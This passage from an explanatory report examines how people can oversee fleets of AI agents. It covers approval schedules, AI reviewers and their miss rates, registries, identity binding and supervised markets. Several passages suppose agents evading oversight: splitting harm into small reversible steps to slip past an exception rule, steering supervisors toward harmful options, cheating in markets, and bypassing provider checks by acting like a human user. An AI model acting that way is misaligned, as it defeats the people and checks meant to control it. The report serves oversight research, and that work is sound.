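| One plan or result for every ten minutes of work | 10 minutes | 1 minute | 11 |
| A random one in 20 of the original requests | 10 minutes | 1 minute | 11 |
| Irreversible actions only (0.8% of all actions) | 12.5 minutes | 1 minute | 13 |
| Actions that an AI reviewer blocks (0.4% of all actions) | 25 minutes | 1 minute | 26 |

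The 0.8 per cent is Anthropic's estimate for its customers' agents, and the 0.4 per cent is the share of harmless actions that its AI reviewer wrongly blocked in a test on employees' work. Other fleets may have very different rates.

Fewer, larger decisions give the supervisor time to think, but each one depends more on how the agent presents the choice. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which 50 professional analysts carried out a statistical analysis with Claude Code. In 86 per cent of cases, they chose the option that the agent had been randomly assigned to favour. Without the agent's influence, the figure would have been at most about 50 per cent. Such questions often have more than one reasonable answer, so the analysts were not necessarily wrong to follow the agent. But approval would offer little protection if the agent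 favoured a harmful option and made it look reasonable.

**Review by exception** means that a person sees only the actions that a rule or another reviewer flags. Similarly, the engineer with three or four sessions lets most of his own work run without prompts but personally checks anything that affects other teams. Harmful actions outside the chosen categories get no human review. If the rule covers only irreversible actions, for instance, an agent could make a long series of small, reversible changes that nobody notices until they have caused serious damage.

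A related shortcut is to treat a lack of response as approval. Alders (2026), in *Claude Code*, criticises a July 2026 release that let the agent carry on if its user did not answer a question within 60 seconds. Such a timeout limits how long an agent can wait, but it lets agents proceed without approval when the supervisor is busiest. In the earlier example with 11 agents and random delays, about 58 per cent of requests wait more than a minute before the supervisor reaches them.

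Sampling lets a person examine a few requests carefully, and if the choice is random, an agent cannot predict which ones. Even a perfect reviewer who checks one request in 20 has only a 5 per cent chance of seeing any given harmful request. An agent that makes 45 such requests has about a 90 per cent chance of being caught at least once.

Using several supervisors, each with their own group of agents, increases the capacity of the whole fleet but not the number of agents per person. A fleet of 100 agents needs 25 supervisors at four agents each, or ten at 11 each. Whetten and colleagues found a correlation between specialisation and performance in their experiment with several operators, which suggests grouping agents by the kind of work they do. Separate groups create a new risk because one supervisor may let an agent copy customer records into a shared folder while another lets a different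 agent publish the folder. Each decision could look reasonable on its own, so somebody also needs to see what all the groups are doing.

**An AI reviewer** that checks actions before the person does reduces the number of requests the most. Cursor reports that its reviewer blocks about 4 per cent of the actions it checks, but that only about 7 per cent of chats interrupt the user, because the agent can often find a safer way to continue. In Anthropic's test, the automatic check blocked 937 of the 1,053 planted commands, or 89 per cent. The testers caught only six that it missed, so having them review every command as well would have raised the total only to 943.

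The AI reviewer's own mistakes are harder for a person to catch, because the person is never asked about the actions it lets through. Anthropic's March version missed 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. On a later set of artificial attacks, improvements reduced the miss rate from 12 to 7 per cent. In real use, among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those with automatic checks contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested. However, users had chosen their own settings, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

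Fatigue could return even with far fewer prompts. If one action in 10,000 is harmful, a reviewer with the March error rates blocks about 48 harmless actions for every harmful one it catches. If every blocked action went to a human supervisor, approval would be the right decision about 98 per cent of the time. Occasionally planting an action that should be refused would show whether the supervisor was still reading the requests.

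Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. In the table's example, an operator could send the supervisor every irreversible action and any other action the AI reviewer blocked. If the reviewer blocked none of the irreversible actions, each agent would need a decision roughly every eight minutes, and one person could supervise nine agents instead of 26.

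## Agents with different owners and no shared dispatcher

An operator can choose which of its own agents' actions go to a human supervisor, but it has no such control over another company's agents. Suppose a furniture maker's agent hires a freight company's agent to ship an order, and the freight agent hires a customs broker's agent to file the paperwork. Nobody assigns all the work, and none of the three companies has a complete record of it. The agents need a way to find and hire each other, and an overseer needs somewhere outside the three companies to see what their agents do.

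### Bidding for a task

*The Contract Net Protocol* (Smith, 1980) describes how machines can share work by awarding each other contracts. The machine that has a task is its manager, and the machine that carries it out is the contractor. Any machine can be both at once, for different tasks.

1. The manager announces the task, with a short description, the conditions a bidder must meet, the information a bid must include, and a deadline.
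2. Each machine that receives the announcement checks whether it meets the conditions and ranks the task against others on offer.
3. An idle machine bids on the task that suits it best.
4. The manager ranks the bids. It awards the contract as soon as it receives a satisfactory bid, or it can choose the best one at the deadline.
5. The contractor does the work and reports the result. It can also split the task and announce the parts, which makes it the manager of those.

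In Smith's simulation of a network that tracks vehicles, the managers chose sensors spread over their whole area, while each sensor chose the nearest manager. Letting each side choose by its own criteria suits companies that would not give a central dispatcher their prices and spare capacity. But Smith's machines were all working on the same problem, so they had no reason to exaggerate their abilities, as a company's agent might.

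Suppose a manager offers a task to 1,000 agents and 50 of them bid. This takes 1,051 messages: 1,000 announcements, 50 bids and one award. A dispatcher that already has a record of which agents are free needs only two, the assignment and the agent's acceptance. Smith's protocol also allows direct assignment if the manager has already identified the agent it needs. On a shared channel such as radio, one announcement reaches every agent and the total falls to 52. Notifying the losing bidders would add 49 messages, and Smith chose not to do so.

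For AI agents, reading task announcements may take more time than sending them. If each agent takes two seconds to decide whether to bid, 1,000 agents spend about 33 minutes in total on the announcement of a single ten-minute task. Ordinary software could first check which agents meet the conditions for bidding. If only 50 qualify, the total falls to 100 seconds.

No single machine's failure can block all the negotiations. Oversight is also spread out, because each manager monitors only its own contractors. A manager can cancel a contract, and the contractor must then cancel any subcontracts. If the furniture maker cancels, the cancellation reaches the broker's agent only if the freight company's agent passes it on.

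### Finding an agent without asking everyone

Newer protocols mostly avoid the broadcast. In Google's Agent2Agent protocol, or A2A, each agent has an Agent Card that lists its provider, skills and network address, and how callers must prove their identity. Another agent can fetch the card from a standard address on the provider's website, find it through a registry, or read the details from its own settings.

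With a registry, hiring an agent can take four messages: a query, a reply, a request and an acceptance. However, a standard card does not include whether the agent is free. If 90 per cent of suitable agents are busy, the client has to ask ten on average, which brings the total to 22 messages, still far below 1,051. A client that wants to compare prices could run a small version of Smith's auction by sending the task to a few agents from the registry.

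A registry's operator can control which agents appear in it and how much each client may see. This gives the operator a point of control over how agents find each other, but not over how they interact, because two agents that have each other's addresses no longer need the registry. A2A also does not define a standard way to query registries. Version 1.0 still left this open, according to Emergence AI, which sells its own registry.

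Other proposals use DNS, the existing system for looking up internet addresses. Agent Community's *The Emerging Agent Discovery Stack* describes a client that finds a company's agent through a DNS record, reads the agent's description elsewhere, and then handles trust and authorisation as a separate step. Different organisations could therefore run the directory and the permission check.

*AI Agent Discovery* (2026), a working draft for an internet standard, covers agents that look for partners both before and during a task. An owner can approve a fixed list of partners in advance, but any new partners an agent finds during the task need to be checked then.

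### Compute and tool providers as chokepoints

Agents with different owners often depend on the same suppliers. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) examines which of these suppliers could help with oversight. One such supplier is the deployer, a company that runs agents or models as a service. A deployer can already see an agent's inputs and outputs, so it can label the agent's actions, monitor them as they happen and keep logs. But users can avoid deployers by running a downloadable model themselves, or combine systems from several deployers so that no deployer sees the whole agent.

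For these cases, Chan and colleagues turned to the companies that supply computing power and tools. A compute provider could notice a customer running a very large number of agents and ask for proof that the customer monitors them. This would miss small deployments, such as a single agent on an office computer, which could still leak a customer list.

A tool provider, such as a bank or a booking site, could refuse requests from agents without an identifier. This puts the check where agents act, as in the payroll example from the first section. The check adds almost no messages because the identifier can travel with the request. Each provider sees only what happens on its own service, which protects privacy but leaves gaps. In the furniture example, the customs authority would see the broker's filing but not an email from the broker's agent sending the furniture maker's customer list to a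 stranger.

An agent can also avoid the check by using the provider's website as a person would. Chan and colleagues suggested that providers could make the route for agents more convenient, or ask for proof of human identity before high-risk actions. Agents have since become much better at using ordinary websites, so convenience alone is probably a weaker incentive than it was in 2024.

### Shared identities and incident reports

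*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proposed shared systems that would work across many services. The first is identity binding, which links an agent to a person or company, much as a number plate links a car to its keeper. A trusted intermediary could keep the identity private and reveal it only when necessary, for instance for a legal claim.

Each running copy of an agent would also have its own ID, which could link it to any sub-agents it creates. Existing login tokens cannot do this across services because each token works for only one service. If all three companies in the furniture example logged these IDs, an investigator could trace the customer list through their records and then ask the intermediary to identify the owner of the agent that leaked it.

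The number of messages depends on how often agents contact the central registry. Suppose 1,000 agents make 50,000 deals a day among themselves. If both sides look each other up before every deal, that takes 200,000 messages a day, and the lookups reveal to the registry who deals with whom. If each agent instead obtains a signed certificate once a day, which the other side can check without contacting anyone, that takes only 2,000 messages and reveals no deals to the registry. Hourly certificates would take 48,000 messages, but an agent that lost its registration could use its old certificate for at most an hour instead of a day.

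Chan and colleagues also want agents and people to be able to report incidents they witness. If an agent runs on its owner's hardware, no intermediary can monitor it, so reports from those who deal with it may be the only information about it. But agents could flood such a system with convincing false reports. Requiring an identity for each report would reduce this, though it might discourage whistle-blowers.

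Another proposal is to give agents separate channels into online services. If a malicious message began to spread between agents, a service could close its agent channel while people kept using the site. The service would need no information about who had assigned the agents their tasks.

### Supervised markets

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) go further in *Distributional AGI Safety*, proposing that agents deal with each other inside a supervised market. They are concerned that general intelligence might first appear in a network of specialised agents that hire each other, though no single agent has it. Testing each agent separately would not detect this.

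Their market is a kind of sandbox economy. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) defines this as a set of linked digital markets where AI agents trade, with a boundary that lets more or less through to the human economy. Tomašev and colleagues would give the market several central components:

- **A directory** holds a cryptographic ID for every agent, tied to the verified legal identity of its owner. Agents that other agents create need one too.
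- **A ledger** records transactions and the main reasons for decisions, in a form that nobody can alter unnoticed.
- **Gateways** control what enters and leaves the market. They also separate its parts, so that an agent that runs code cannot directly query one that holds data.
- **Circuit breakers** respond to warning signs such as a sudden rise in transactions. They can raise fees or limit a few agents' activity, or in an emergency pause everything non-essential.

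The market's operator assigns no tasks, because buyers and sellers still choose each other, but it can see transactions, refuse access, halt trade and trace each deal to an owner. These powers cover much of what the overseer in the first section wanted. A pause in trading does not necessarily stop an agent that runs on its owner's computer, so Tomašev and colleagues also require every agent to have a reliable shutdown mechanism, and want the system to track all the work it has passed to others.

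Another suggestion is to discourage spam with a tiny tax on messages between agents. At a tenth of a cent per message, announcing a task to 1,000 agents would cost $1, almost a third of the value of a ten-minute task for an agent whose work is worth $20 an hour. A registry query and one direct request would together cost a fifth of a cent. The tax would therefore favour suppliers that a buyer already knows over newcomers who depend on open announcements.

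For high-stakes tasks, an agent would have to pay a deposit, which it would lose if an independent AI overseer found that it had acted maliciously or negligently. Suppose an agent can gain $1,000 by cheating, keeps the gain even if caught, and is caught one time in five. The deposit then has to exceed $5,000 to make cheating unprofitable on average. A large company could easily lock up that much for every task, but a small one might not be able to.

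Tomašev and colleagues want human approval before the market's outputs affect the real world, but they warn that the number of interactions could make this infeasible. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) similarly finds that agents operate too fast and at too large a scale for traditional monitoring. The market would therefore depend mostly on automatic rules, and Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge many of these still need development.

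The table compares the three approaches, using the example of 50,000 deals a day.

| Approach | What is central | What the parties decide | Extra messages | Effect on privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checks by compute and tool providers | Nothing that everyone shares, since each provider sets its own conditions | Partners, terms and which services to use | Almost none | Each provider sees its own customers' activity |
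| Shared identities and incident reports | The identity registry, the certifiers and the office that receives reports | Partners, terms and how to supervise their own agents | 2,000 to 200,000 a day, plus one per incident | The registry can name owners, and may see who deals with whom |
| Supervised market | The directory, ledger, gateways and circuit breakers | Partners and prices, within the market's rules | At least 50,000 ledger entries a day | The operator may be able to read every deal and the reasons for it |

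### Power over the registry

I think the most serious objection to these proposals is the power they give to whoever runs the central parts. The operator of a registry that can exclude dangerous agents can also use it to exclude competitors' agents. In 2024, Chan and colleagues pointed out that so few companies dominate cloud computing that monitoring all their customers would amount to monitoring much of society. If banks and other services accepted agents only from certified deployers, users would have to accept those deployers' terms, including any excessive logging.

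Tomašev and colleagues recognise the same danger in their own design. Powerful people, or a group of agents, could capture the market's central components and disable the safeguards or use them as weapons. The danger remains even if those components don't assign tasks, since the power to exclude an agent can be as valuable as the power to give it work.

Dividing the functions among organisations would help. The one that issues identities does not need to read the ledger, and the one that can pause trading does not need to know every agent's owner. Tomašev and colleagues recommend several independent overseers, and *Visibility into AI Agents* suggests free, automatic certificates like those the non-profit Let's Encrypt issues to websites. The companies could also run the registry jointly, although reaching agreement among machines that may be faulty takes many more messages than using a trusted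 centre.

A poor system could also be hard to replace once everyone depends on it. Chan and colleagues compare this with the protocol that internet providers use to share routes, which does not verify the routes they announce. In 2008 a Pakistani provider tried to block YouTube within the country and accidentally took it down worldwide. Networks have been slow to adopt a safer version, partly because each benefits only once enough others switch.

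### Agents that stay outside

Owners with something to hide have the strongest reason not to register their agents. A supervised market can therefore look safe while the worst behaviour happens elsewhere. An identity requirement works only if it applies to something those owners cannot easily get elsewhere, such as a bank transfer. *Visibility into AI Agents* suggests limiting such requirements to high-risk services, such as laboratories that handle pathogens. This limit would also reduce the loss of privacy.

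Registration does not make an agent trustworthy. Chan and colleagues describe TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them. One study found that websites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than those without it, probably because dubious sites had more to gain from the label. A certificate for agents could attract dubious operators in the same way unless someone inspects the certifiers.

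### Who pays for the harm

An identity system can show whose agent leaked the customer list, but not who should pay. The broker's agent sent it, the freight company chose the broker, and the furniture maker gave the freight company more data than it needed. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* leaves this question open.

Tomašev and colleagues suggest a legal structure for groups of agents similar to company law, which can hold a firm liable without deciding which employee was at fault. The comparison works less well for agents with different owners, because a firm has its own assets and management, while a group of agents from three companies, working together for an afternoon, has neither. Compulsory insurance could provide the money to pay claims. It would also give insurers a reason to refuse agents without proper controls, but insurers would then become another group with the power to exclude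 agents.

The law could also reward owners who cooperate. *Visibility into AI Agents* suggests considering an owner's use of identifiers and monitoring when deciding liability, as American health privacy rules already do for some security practices. This would encourage ordinary businesses to use them without forbidding anyone else to run an agent.

### Official work on agent identity

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) set up a programme in February 2026 to support industry standards and open protocols for agents. According to NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), the programme will produce voluntary guidelines, research on how agents prove their identity, and security tests. NIST asked for comments on agent security by 9 March and on a paper about identity and authorisation by 2 April. The law firm Pillsbury reports that NIST also planned listening sessions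 with the finance, health care and education sectors.

The guidance from Singapore and from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, described in the first section, recommends verifiable identities for agents. An organisation can apply that to its own agents now, but dealing with other companies' agents requires identities that both sides recognise. A voluntary standard could provide those for the furniture maker, the freight company and the broker. Fraudsters could ignore it, so a bank would still have to decide whether to accept payments from agents without a recognised identity.
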